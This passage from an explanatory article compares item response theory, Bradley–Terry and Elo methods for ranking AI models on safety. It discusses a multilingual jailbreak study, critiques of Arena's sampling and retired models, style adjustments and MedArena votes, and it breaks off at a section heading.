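If every model answers every prompt equally often, this simplest version ranks models exactly as their failure rates do. Many studies add a discrimination term, α, which measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones:

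P(safe) = σ(α(θ − β))

Failures on prompts with high discrimination then lower a model's score more. Discrimination measures how informative a prompt is about a model's general safety, not how much harm a bad answer would do, so a prompt that elicits bomb instructions from a seemingly random handful of models would get little weight.

### The multilingual jailbreak study

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford University, is the largest test of this approach on safety data that also compares it with Bradley–Terry. The researchers tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on 315 jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to break its safety rules, in ten languages. They ran most of the models at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and each configuration answered every prompt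 ten times in every language.

This produced about 1.9 million answers, or 31,500 per configuration, but they are far from independent. For a configuration with a failure rate of 5%, the standard error is somewhere between 0.12 percentage points, if all the answers were independent, and 1.2 points, if all 100 answers to a prompt, across languages and repetitions, were perfectly correlated.

GPT-5.2 judged the answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as safe. They then fitted this equation:

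P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

| Term | Meaning | Separate value for each |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Safety in English | Configuration |
| δ | Change in safety outside English | Configuration and language |
| β | Hardness in English | Prompt |
| γ | General hardness of the language | Language |
| τ | Additional hardness of the prompt in that language | Prompt and language |
| α | Discrimination | Prompt |

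In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. For other languages, the data alone can't separate γ from τ, because raising γ and lowering every τ by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. To separate them, the researchers chose the 40 prompts that behaved most consistently across languages and held their τ values near zero. These anchor prompts serve the same purpose as the shared comments in the hate speech study. The fit also pulled most other τ values toward zero unless the data strongly supported a difference.

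Failure rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%. Twenty-two of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, although earlier work had led the researchers to expect more failures in languages with less training data. Those 22 included all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, which together failed on 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones.

The τ values also exposed faults in the test. One prompt asked how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm, but the Bengali translation asked how to warm the car up. The prompt had one of the highest τ values in the study. A raw failure rate would count answers to it against the models, whereas the equation attributes much of the problem to the prompt.

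### Why the jailbreak rankings differed

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, treating each safe or unsafe answer as a comparison. Its ranking correlated at 0.806 with the ranking by θ. The raw failure rate correlated with θ almost equally, at 0.811, and 43% of configurations moved at least ten places between those two rankings. A move of ten places is smaller than it sounds, because one model can take up four places with nearly identical configurations.

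Much of the difference probably comes from what the scores measure. θ describes safety in English, while the failure rate and the Bradley–Terry score each cover all ten languages. When the researchers compared failure rates with θ + δ within one language at a time, agreement (weighted Cohen's kappa) was above 0.90 in every language. Changing the reference language also changed the ranking by θ, and the versions had an average correlation of 0.88. Removing the discrimination term barely changed the safety estimates, which had a correlation of 0.977 with the originals.

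So the 0.806 isn't good evidence that item response theory and Bradley–Terry give different answers to the same question. Someone choosing a model for users in ten languages should rank models by their average estimated safety across those languages, not by θ alone.

The equation predicted well which answers were safe. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen safe answer gets a higher predicted probability of safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one. On answers randomly left out of the fit, the equation's AUC was 0.939, against 0.894 for the best simpler method. The equation was weaker on new families of models. When all of a developer's models were left out, its AUC was 0.834, below the 0.863 for a simple table of past failure rates for each prompt and language.

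The judge could also have affected the comparison between languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that two other AI judges scored safety answers more leniently in languages with less training data. The gap between the most leniently and most strictly scored languages was 0.63 points on a five-point scale for one judge and 1.28 for the other. If GPT-5.2 has the same tendency, answers in English would look less safe than they are.

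Zhang and colleagues had two people check 300 of GPT-5.2's verdicts, and they agreed with 93% and 97% of them. That is reassuring, but 30 answers per language are too few to rule out a bias of a few percentage points. Using Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge instead raised GPT-4o-mini's failure rate from 6.6% to 9.7% and Grok's from 28.8% to 32.7%, but the order of the three models in that check stayed the same.

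### When one safety score isn't enough

The equation gives each configuration a single underlying level of safety, adjusted for language. Zhang and colleagues found that a single level suited their jailbreak prompts, because models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of behaviour, with 192 models and more than 5,000 questions from eight benchmarks. It found three dimensions, named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The two results are compatible, since jailbreak prompts mostly test refusal.

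Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used item response theory to shorten tests. An adaptive test bases each question on the model's earlier answers, so it can skip questions that are much too easy or too hard. On several benchmarks, rankings from about ten such questions had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full ranking. Raw failure rates from an adaptive test would be misleading because each model answers different questions, so the ranking depends on good estimates of each question's difficulty.

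Those estimates may be less reliable for AI than for school exams. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data that the standard methods were designed for. An exam board may have thousands of candidates for each question, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimated 2,835 values of τ from 16 models, at 61 settings.

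## Fitting Bradley–Terry strengths to uneven comparisons

Pairwise comparisons largely cancel out the effects of hard prompts and severe raters, but a model's win rate still depends on which other models it was compared with. Bradley–Terry corrects for this dependence.

### From wins to strengths

With θᵢ as the strength of model i, the chance that it beats model j is:

P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

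Here σ is the logistic function, as in item response theory. Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. The difference in strengths is the log-odds of a win, meaning the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance of winning and the chance of losing.

Suppose i and j met nᵢⱼ times and i won wᵢⱼ of those comparisons. The likelihood of a set of strengths is the probability that they give to the results that actually occurred. Its logarithm is a sum over all models i and j:

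log-likelihood = Σ wᵢⱼ ln σ(θᵢ − θⱼ)

The best-fitting strengths make this sum as large as possible. At the maximum, its derivative with respect to each strength is zero. The derivative of ln σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), so after collecting the terms for model i, the condition becomes:

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ σ(θᵢ − θⱼ)

The left side is the number of comparisons model i won, and the right side is the number the strengths predict it would win. A computer adjusts the strengths until the two totals match for every model.

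Individual results enter these equations only through each model's total wins. A model gets credit for facing strong opponents, but no extra credit for beating a strong one and losing to a weak one rather than the reverse.

Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the scale used for Elo ratings:

rating = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × θ

The multiplier is about 173.7, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The 1000 is an arbitrary starting point, so the ratings are only relative. If every model became more dangerous to the same degree, all the ratings could stay the same.

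Published descriptions sometimes leave out the division by ln 10. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, describe multiplying the strengths by 400 and adding 1000. If the strengths are in natural logarithms, omitting the division would make every gap between models 2.3 times as large without changing their order.

### When win rate and Bradley–Terry disagree

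In this invented example, a win means that a rater judged the model's answer safer, and there are no ties:

| Pair | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 200 | A won 160, C won 40 |
| A and B | 20 | B won 12, A won 8 |
| B and C | 10 | B won 9, C won 1 |

There are two ways to calculate a win rate from these results. The pooled win rate is a model's total wins divided by its total comparisons. The opponent-averaged win rate is the average of the model's win percentages against each opponent.

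| Model | Pooled win rate | Opponent-averaged win rate | Bradley–Terry rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 168 / 220 = 76.4% | (80% + 40%) / 2 = 60% | 1053 |
| B | 21 / 30 = 70.0% | (60% + 90%) / 2 = 75% | 1136 |
| C | 41 / 210 = 19.5% | (20% + 10%) / 2 = 15% | 811 |

The pooled win rate ranks A first, although B won most of their direct comparisons and also did better against C. A leads because 91% of its comparisons were against C, the weakest model, compared with only a third of B's.

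Bradley–Terry puts B ahead of A by about 0.48 in log-odds, or 83 points. With these strengths, A should win 160.3 of its 200 comparisons with C and 7.7 of its 20 with B, a total of 168, which is the number it won. B's predicted wins are 12.3 against A and 8.7 against C, a total of 21.

B's lead isn't secure, however. Its standard error is about 72 points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly −58 to +223. Another million comparisons between A and C would hardly narrow it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 30 comparisons that include B. An evaluator with money for 50 more judgements should use them on comparisons that include B.

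Averaging over opponents gives the same order as Bradley–Terry here and needs no fitting, but it is unreliable when models haven't all met the same opponents. If B had never met C, B's average would be 60%, based only on its 12 wins in 20 comparisons with A. A's average would also be 60%, so the two would tie, whereas Bradley–Terry would still put B about 70 points ahead.

### Why equal pairings give equal orders

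If every pair of models is compared equally often, pooled win rate and Bradley–Terry always rank the models in the same order. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) prove this in an appendix to their paper on *fev-bench*, a benchmark for forecasting models.

To prove this, suppose model j has a higher fitted strength than model k. Then j has a higher predicted chance of beating any third model, and it is predicted to win more than half of its comparisons with k. Since both models met every opponent the same number of times, j's predicted total of wins is higher than k's. Each model's predicted total equals its observed total, so j must also have won more comparisons. The same reasoning shows that models with equal strengths have equal win rates.

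Shchur and colleagues ran every forecasting model on the same 100 tasks, so they could report win rates instead of Bradley–Terry strengths. The result also helps explain why Daynauth and colleagues found that the two methods agreed more closely on their data, where comparisons were more even, than on Arena's votes.

In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove a more general version for unlimited data. Some models can appear more often than others, as long as the chance of two models meeting is proportional to the product of how often each one appears. This condition rules out steering particular models toward particular opponents.

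The proof includes imaginary comparisons of each model with itself and counts each one as half a win. Real data has no such comparisons, which matters if one strong model appears in a large share of the votes. Its rivals often face it, but it never faces itself, so its win rate overstates its strength.

Arena's data don't meet even the looser condition. Tang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between the strengths of the two models in a comparison, so strong models tended to face strong opponents. A pooled win rate would understate the strong models' strength.

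An evaluator can avoid the problem when designing the test. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026), a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, compares each new model with the same 20 reference models on 70 texts. An AI judge can complete these roughly 1,400 comparisons for around $7. Because every candidate goes through nearly the same comparisons, win rates and Bradley–Terry strengths should rank the candidates almost identically. Small differences can remain, partly because the judge sometimes declines to assess a pair.

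For this to work, the reference models must vary widely in strength. Lin and Lensenmayer chose theirs from nearly 200 models so that the win rates were spaced fairly evenly from about 2% to 96%. A safety test built the same way would need some reference models safe enough to beat the leading candidates at least occasionally.

### Disconnected groups and infinite strengths

Bradley–Terry can rank two models that were never compared directly, provided comparisons with other models link them. Suppose one laboratory compares only models A and C, and another compares only B and D. Adding 500 points to the ratings of both B and D wouldn't change the predicted results of either laboratory's comparisons, so we can't tell from the data whether A is safer than B.

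A few linking comparisons aren't much better than none. If A and B were then compared twice and each won once, the fit would rate them equal, but the gap between them would have a standard error of about 246 points. Error also builds up along a chain of models. With 100 comparisons between each pair of evenly matched neighbours, the standard error is about 35 points for the gap between two neighbours and about 69 for the gap between two models four links apart.

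Even a connected set of models can have no finite solution. Suppose B had won all 30 of its comparisons in the earlier example. The fit would have to predict 30 wins for B, but the logistic function never reaches 1, so any finite strength predicts fewer. Raising B's strength always improves the fit, so the best estimate is infinite. The same happens to a model that has won its only comparison, so it ties with a model that has won 3,000 out of 3,000.

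Lester Ford gave the general condition for finite strengths in 1957. For every way of dividing the models into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. If two models have beaten all the rest and never lost to them, both have infinite strengths relative to the rest, although the gap between the two may be finite.

Without a penalty, the Bradley–Terry fit has no finite strength for a model that has won every comparison. Ranking software may not make this obvious, because it can stop at a large number that depends on its settings. Angelopoulos and colleagues keep the strengths finite by adding a penalty for extreme values, a form of shrinkage. This is likely to matter in safety rankings, where a good model with few comparisons may not have lost any yet.

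Thin connections between models can cause errors even when a finite solution exists. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated 2,000 comparisons among seven models with known strengths. Bradley–Terry recovered the true order when any model could meet any other, but misplaced the four weakest models when each could meet only some of the others. The simulated results followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the restricted pairings were enough to cause the errors.

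### Giving every pair the same weight

An ordinary fit gives the most influence to the pairs compared most often. Reweighting divides each comparison's contribution to the log-likelihood by the number of times its pair was compared, so every pair has the same total weight. In the example with A, B and C, one comparison between B and C then counts as much as 20 comparisons between A and C.

B's lead grows only from 83 points to about 85. If every pair of models has been compared, the proof for equal pairings also implies that the reweighted ranking matches the ranking by each model's average win rate across opponents.

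If a single strength per model explains the results, reweighting makes no difference with enough data, because the ordinary and reweighted fits both approach the true strengths. Reweighting matters when a single strength is only an approximation, because the ordinary fit then describes the most frequently compared pairs best, while the reweighted fit describes all pairs about equally well. Reweighting also makes the estimates noisier, since a pair compared twice has as much influence as one compared 2,000 times.

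Scale AI's *Methodology* describes this kind of weighting for the company's pairwise leaderboards and notes that it wasn't strictly necessary, because each pair of models had been compared almost equally often. Arena depends on it more. According to Arena's policy, last updated in April 2026, the weighting keeps scores unbiased however often the site chooses each model. That can be true only if every pair has some chance of being compared, because weighting can't supply the result of a comparison that never took place.

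### When one strength isn't enough

Tang and colleagues constructed a case in which this limitation puts two models in the wrong order, even with unlimited data. Elo ratings have the same problem because they estimate the same strengths as Bradley–Terry, updating after each comparison.

The example has five players, and player 1 is the strongest. A stronger player always has a better than even chance against a weaker one, and does at least as well against every other opponent. The true order is therefore clear. However, the players meet in only four combinations:

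| Pair that meets | Chance that the first player wins |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 99% |
| 2 and 4 | 70% |
| 4 and 5 | 51% |
| 3 and 5 | 99% |

In the Bradley–Terry fit, player 3 is far stronger than player 5, player 5 is about as strong as player 4, and player 4 is only a little weaker than player 2. The fit therefore places player 3 above player 2 by 3.71 in log-odds, or about 640 Elo points, which implies that player 3 would win 98% of the games between them. Player 2 would actually win 60% of those games.

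The usual checks would not reveal the mistake. The fitted strengths reproduce all four observed win rates exactly, so checking the fit would not expose the error. Reweighting changes nothing, because the four pairs already meet equally often. Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games and calculated intervals by resampling them, as Arena does. Player 2's interval ran from 0.72 to 1.17 and player 3's from 4.18 to 4.68, so the wrong order looked certain. The remedy is to have players 2 and 3 play each other.

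The example is extreme, and the evidence from real votes is milder. Tang and colleagues tested whether Bradley–Terry fully explained the results in eight datasets, including chess, tennis and 1.5 million Arena votes on 129 models. They used half of each dataset to build additional predictors and checked whether these improved the fit on the other half. They rejected Bradley–Terry for all eight.

For Arena, the first set of predictors showed no significant departure. A second set, designed to detect results that a single strength can't describe, showed a significant one (p = 0.001), but with so many votes, even departures too small to matter can be significant. More flexible methods were no better at predicting Arena votes. Elo had an average prediction error of 0.6607, compared with 0.6619 for a method that used a separate win rate for each pair and 0.693 for predicting 50% for every vote.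 A single strength seems to be a good approximation for general preference. Safety may be different, since one model can be safer on medical questions and another on requests for malicious code.

### Unequal sampling and retired models on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, is the main critical study of how Arena chooses which models visitors compare. It combines records of 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had complained to Arena that one of its models on the leaderboard was getting too few comparisons.

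Researchers who collected about 5,800 comparisons over three months found that some models appeared far more often than others. On each developer's busiest day, its most frequently shown model took part in up to 34% of comparisons for Google and OpenAI, 22.0% for xAI and 3.3% for Reka, a small company. Because each day's sample was small, chance will have exaggerated these peaks somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain the tenfold difference between Reka and the two largest figures.

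If Bradley–Terry's assumptions hold, unequal sampling doesn't bias the scores, but it makes those of rarely shown models less certain. It also gives some developers more data to learn from. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. On a test made from Arena prompts, the version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a rival model, and the version trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The 70% version did slightly worse than the version without Arena data on MMLU, a general knowledge test. A developer could improve its place in a safety ranking in the same way without making its model safer on other prompts.

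The study also found that Arena had effectively stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open-weight models.

A retired model's old results stay in the calculation, but the prompts visitors send change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model that was especially good in French would not benefit from this change.

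Singh and colleagues simulated the effect with four models and two types of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 comparisons came mainly from the first type, and the next 1,000 moved toward the second. Removing D halfway changed the order of the other models. A and D ranked lower than when all four models stayed, and B and C ranked higher. The researchers chose large differences between the tasks, so the simulation shows that this can happen but not how much it affected Arena.

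"The Leaderboard Illusion" is best known for its finding about private testing. Some developers could test many versions of a model on Arena before choosing one to release, and Meta tested 27 before launching Llama 4. Choosing the version with the highest score favours lucky versions as well as good ones. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them.

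Luck alone should have a modest effect. Each copy's 95% interval was about 20 points on either side, which implies a standard error of roughly 10. The best of 10 identical copies would then score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20. Singh and colleagues simulated larger gains, but their versions also differed in quality, and the paper has inconsistent figures for the gain, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

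LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed several of the study's claims but promised some changes. LMArena would clearly mark retired models and state that every developer could test several versions. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, the released model's score would be "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. LMArena argued that new votes quickly remove the bias from choosing the luckiest version. Under the 2026 policy, the site usually shows public models equally often, but shows new and leading models more.

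New votes reduce the bias that comes from choosing a version that scored well partly by luck. If a score combines 2,000 votes from before the choice and 2,000 from after it, about half the original bias remains, and it shrinks further as more votes arrive. But new votes don't remove the advantage of having tested more versions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, criticised Arena's first public response for not addressing this point, since a developer that can test dozens of versions and hide the poor results has a strong incentive to do so. The promised changes also leave the old records of retired models in the calculation.

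### Adjusting for length and formatting

Evaluators can extend the Bradley–Terry formula to include other influences on a vote. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an extended version used in RedTeam Arena, a game in which people try to make models say target phrases. It rates models, phrases and players together, so a model need not rank lower just because it faced unusually skilled attackers.

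The most common addition is the style of the answers:

P(A wins) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)

Each Δ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the amount of bold text, measured in standard deviations. Each γ is the effect of that feature, estimated along with the strengths. A model's θ then describes how often it would win if both answers had the same style.

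Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied this method to Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They analysed 137,113 votes on 116 models, leaving out ties. After adjusting for other formatting and for which models wrote the answers, they found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, equivalent to about 30 rating points. When they also adjusted for length, vocabulary and sentence structure, the figure fell to 11%, or 18 points.

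The formatting adjustment changed the ratings little overall (the old and new ratings had a correlation of 0.985), but it moved some models many places in the ranking. Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 15th, while GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. With the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places.

Compar:IA's own leaderboard lets visitors turn its style adjustment on and off, which can change which model ranks first. When Zilinskas and colleagues checked it in July 2026, turning the adjustment on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

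These large movements come from factors that only weakly influence individual votes. When adjusted for formatting alone, the formula correctly identified the winner in 63.5% of the comparisons used to fit it. Also adjusting for length and language raised this only to 64.2%.

It isn't clear that the adjusted ranking is better. If bold text sways voters regardless of content, adjusting for formatting removes a bias, but if better models organise their answers more clearly, it removes part of what makes those answers good. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with seven tests of ability that don't rely on votes. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well than the original with all seven, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.3 wasn't among the models they could match to the broadest of these tests, so that comparison doesn't cover the largest change.

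GPT-OSS-120B was the clinicians' favourite in the EPFL study despite its high failure rate. In the French data, it fell 19 places after the formatting adjustment and 48 after the full one, the largest fall of any model. Its style may have helped it with the clinicians too, but the voters and prompts were different, so confirming this would require applying the same adjustment to the EPFL votes.

In safety comparisons, adjusting for length would remove some of the credit that a longer answer earns for including a warning or a necessary medical test. Bold text and headings are less likely to make an answer safer, so adjusting for them is easier to defend.

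Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the original and adjusted rankings side by side. They propose testing which is closer to the truth with an experiment that changes how answers are presented but keeps their content the same. A safety evaluator could do this cheaply by showing raters the same answers with and without formatting.

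## Updating Elo ratings one comparison at a time

Elo's one-at-a-time updates suit chess federations, because games take place around the world over many years. An evaluator who already has all the judgements in one file has less reason to update ratings this way.

### The update rule

Before a comparison between models A and B, Elo computes A's expected score E, which is its predicted chance of winning. After the comparison, it adjusts A's rating R:

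E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

new R_A = R_A + K(S − E)

S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K is the step size. B's rating changes by the same amount as A's, in the opposite direction. Suppose K is 32, A is rated 1200 and B is rated 1000. A's expected score is 0.76, so A gains about 8 points by winning and loses about 24 by losing.

The expected score E is the Bradley–Terry probability on the Elo scale. The actual score minus the expected score, S − E, is the slope of the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood for that one comparison, so each update moves the ratings slightly in the direction that makes the latest result more probable. At the full Bradley–Terry fit, S − E adds up to zero for every model, so the upward and downward moves balance. But each new result still moves the ratings, so Elo with a fixed K fluctuates around the Bradley–Terry values instead of settling on them. Arena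 describes this as both a drawback and a benefit, because the ratings never converge but do adapt when the data change.

### How an even record produces a gap

Suppose models A and B both start at 1000, K is 32 and each beats the other once. If A wins first, it rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. B's expected score in the second comparison is then 0.454, so it gains 17.5 points for winning, more than the 16 it lost. B finishes at 1001.5 and A at 998.5. If B had won first, A would have finished 3 points ahead.

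Longer streaks have much larger effects. If A wins 50 comparisons in a row and B wins the next 50, B finishes about 450 points ahead, which implies a 93% chance of beating A. With K = 4, B's lead is about 66 points. Bradley–Terry gives the two models equal ratings.

The order of comparisons can easily affect a safety test run in batches. If model A is safer on cybersecurity prompts and model B on medical ones, the final ratings depend heavily on which batch came last. Real votes are usually more mixed, but their order still matters. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) describes a demonstration in which replaying Arena's votes in reverse changed the ratings substantially.

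### Choosing the step size

A large K corrects a wrong rating quickly, but it also gives more weight to luck in recent results. The following estimates are for two models compared only with each other. The last column assumes the better model wins 55% of comparisons, which corresponds to a true lead of about 35 points.

| K | Comparisons needed to halve an error in the gap | Typical random error in the gap | Chance that the worse model is ahead |
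|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 13 points | under 1% |
| 4 | 60 | 26 points | 9% |
| 32 | 7 | 76 points | 32% |

Once the ratings have reached the right level, more comparisons don't reduce the random error, because the latest ones have the same influence however many came before them. After 1,000 comparisons, Elo with K = 32 would still put these models in the wrong order about a third of the time, while counting wins would do so less than 0.1% of the time.

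A very small K has the opposite problem. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) simulated three models in which A had a 51% chance of beating B, B had a 75% chance of beating C, and A and C never met. With K = 1, B finished at 1454 and A at 1434, the wrong order, even after averaging over 100 different sequences of the same results. With K = 16, A finished at 1460 and B at 1453. B probably ranked above A at K = 1 because B gained points by beating C, while A, which met only B, hadn't had enough comparisons to catch up.

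### Averaging over shuffled orders

If the order of the comparisons is arbitrary, an evaluator can shuffle them many times, compute Elo for each order and average the ratings. Any one order favours models that happened to win late, but these advantages largely cancel in the average.

Boubdir and colleagues tested the effect of comparison order on 1,000 simulated comparisons between two models. When the better model won at least 60% of the time, a single order was usually enough. When the models were nearly equal, their ratings often crossed, and the ratings averaged across orders became stable only after about 100 shuffles. Human judgements gave similar results. Two Flan models with a 64–36 split kept the same ranking throughout. The ratings of two Dolly models with a 51–49 split were unstable until the researchers averaged over 100 orders and kept K fairly small.

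Daynauth and colleagues argue that shuffling the comparisons isn't enough. They averaged Elo ratings over 10,000 orders, with K = 25, and then repeated the whole procedure. The two runs ranked two of the 11 models differently. However, random order should shift the gap between two such averages by only about one point, so the swap suggests the two models were practically tied. A ranking that reported them as tied would have been stable.

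The better argument against shuffling is that it takes thousands of passes through the data to approximate what Bradley–Terry computes directly. The evaluator also still has to choose K, and if K is too small, the ratings stay close to their starting values no matter how many shuffles the evaluator runs.

### When the order carries information

In chess, recent games deserve more weight because players improve and decline. Roland Daynauth told Michigan Engineering that AI models, by contrast, don't change between releases and can play many games at once. That holds for models with fixed weights, but a company can change a hosted model without changing its name.

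Chatbot Arena ran into this problem in 2023. On 27 June, OpenAI's service automatically switched GPT-4 from its March version to its June version, and the site counted votes for both as votes for one model. When its operators later separated them, the March version had a rating of 1201 and the June version 1152 (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena*, 2023). That gap implies that the March version would win about 57% of comparisons between them.

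The operators couldn't be sure the model had become worse, because the site's visitors might have changed over the summer and the March version had never faced the models added after July. So the operators put the March version back on the site, and it was still doing well after 1,000 new votes.

Elo updates applied in the original order would have moved GPT-4's rating toward the level of the June version, while a single Bradley–Terry fit would have averaged the two versions. Shuffling the votes removes Elo's advantage because it mixes those from before and after the change. The same could happen in a safety ranking if a developer tightened a model's filters halfway through the test. Evaluators should record the exact version of each model and rate each version separately. If the developer doesn't disclose versions, fitting Bradley–Terry separately to early and late comparisons can show whether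 the model changed, provided the prompts and raters stayed similar.

### Why Chatbot Arena left Elo

*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the site in May 2023 with an Elo leaderboard based on about a week of votes. The ratings varied too much, and the operators couldn't find a K that kept them stable while letting new models rise quickly. They began averaging the ratings over 1,000 shuffled orders of the votes. This stabilised the ratings, but the confidence intervals were too wide because they included the variation between orders.

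In December, with more than 130,000 votes, LMSYS switched to Bradley–Terry. Its two main reasons were that the site had the complete history of votes and that most models didn't change over time. The new ratings were very similar to the shuffled Elo averages, and the rankings were almost the same. The main improvement was in the intervals, which were now wider for new models with few votes than for established ones.

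### Four methods on even and uneven data

"Ranking Unraveled" (Daynauth and colleagues) tested Elo, Bradley–Terry, Glicko and a Markov-chain method. Glicko measures the uncertainty in a rating with a deviation, which shrinks as results accumulate and works like a K that adjusts automatically. Against an opponent whose rating is known exactly, a deviation of 350 points gives a step size of about 350, and a deviation of 50 gives about 14.

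In the Markov-chain method, imaginary walkers move between models. At each step, a walker picks one of its current model's comparisons at random and goes to the winner with, say, 80% probability. Models where walkers spend more time rank higher.

The researchers tested the methods on the uneven Arena votes and the smaller, nearly even set described earlier. In one test, they took groups of three models in which the first usually beat the second and the second usually beat the third, and measured how often the final ranking kept that order. In another, they fitted each method to 75% of the comparisons and used it to predict the rest. The F1 score for this test measures how closely the predicted numbers of wins match the actual ones, with 1 as a perfect match.

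| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, even set | F1, Arena | F1, even set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

On the even set, Elo, Bradley–Terry, Glicko and the Markov chain predicted results about equally well. On Arena's uneven votes, Elo predicted best, but Bradley–Terry preserved more of the orderings. The agreement between Elo's ranking and Glicko's fell from 0.93 on the even set to 0.86 on Arena's votes, and its agreement with the Markov chain's ranking fell from 0.89 to 0.74.

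The low percentages for the even set are probably weak evidence about the methods. The set has only about 52 comparisons per pair, so many of the majorities are due to chance, and a good ranking should sometimes differ from them.

Bradley–Terry's low prediction score is more puzzling. Daynauth and colleagues say the method overestimates strong models, and give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. Its F1 score was 0.82 with Bradley–Terry and 0.95 with Elo. But a standard Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each model's total wins in the data it was fitted to. With so many comparisons, it should also come close to GPT-4 Turbo's total wins in a random quarter of the votes. The low score may reflect how the analysis treated ties, or pairs with few comparisons, rather than a fault in Bradley–Terry.

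The researchers also tried 100 values of the setting for each method that has one. Elo's predictions varied most, especially on the smaller set, and its best K was below the commonly used 32. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley–Terry for most others, and they advise against Elo. The advice about Elo is sound for fixed models, but the case for Glicko is weaker. Glicko was less sensitive to its settings than Elo, but on the uneven votes it predicted slightly worse than Elo and kept far fewer orders than Bradley–Terry.

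### Elo and Bradley–Terry on the same medical votes

MedArena, the platform where clinicians vote on answers to their own questions, allows a direct comparison. Wu and colleagues started every model at 1000, set K to 4 and computed both kinds of rating from the same votes. Their full table covers ten models, with ranks in brackets here:

| Model | Elo | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1102 (1) | 1139 (1) |
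| GPT-4o | 1072 (2) | 1119 (2) |
| Perplexity Sonar Large | 1009 (3) | 1041 (3) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1008 (4) | 1031 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 986 (5) | 1004 (6) |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 982 (6) | 976 (8) |
| o3-mini | 981 (7) | 1011 (5) |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 979 (8) | 810 (10) |
| o1 | 977 (9) | 987 (7) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 902 (10) | 882 (9) |

Elo and Bradley–Terry rank the same models in the first four places, and their rank correlation is 0.89. Places five to nine by Elo are within 9 points of one another, so changes there mean little. Adjusting Bradley–Terry for answer style had a larger effect at the top, moving Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from first to third.

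The methods disagree most about Gemini Flash 1.5. Its Bradley–Terry interval runs from 576 to 951, which suggests it had very few comparisons. With K = 4, a loss to an equally rated model lowers a rating by only 2 points, so the model's drop from 1000 to 979 corresponds to roughly ten more losses than wins. Its Elo rating stayed near the starting value because it had too few comparisons to move far. Without this model, the correlation between the two sets of ratings rises from 0.81 to 0.99.

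Elo also makes the result look much more certain than it is. Gemini Flash 1.5 has the narrowest Elo interval in the table, from 961 to 994, entirely above Claude's. But its Bradley–Terry interval overlaps with Claude's, so we can't tell from the votes which of the two is worse. In a safety ranking, a dangerous model with little data could look reliably average in the same way.

### Early harmlessness scores

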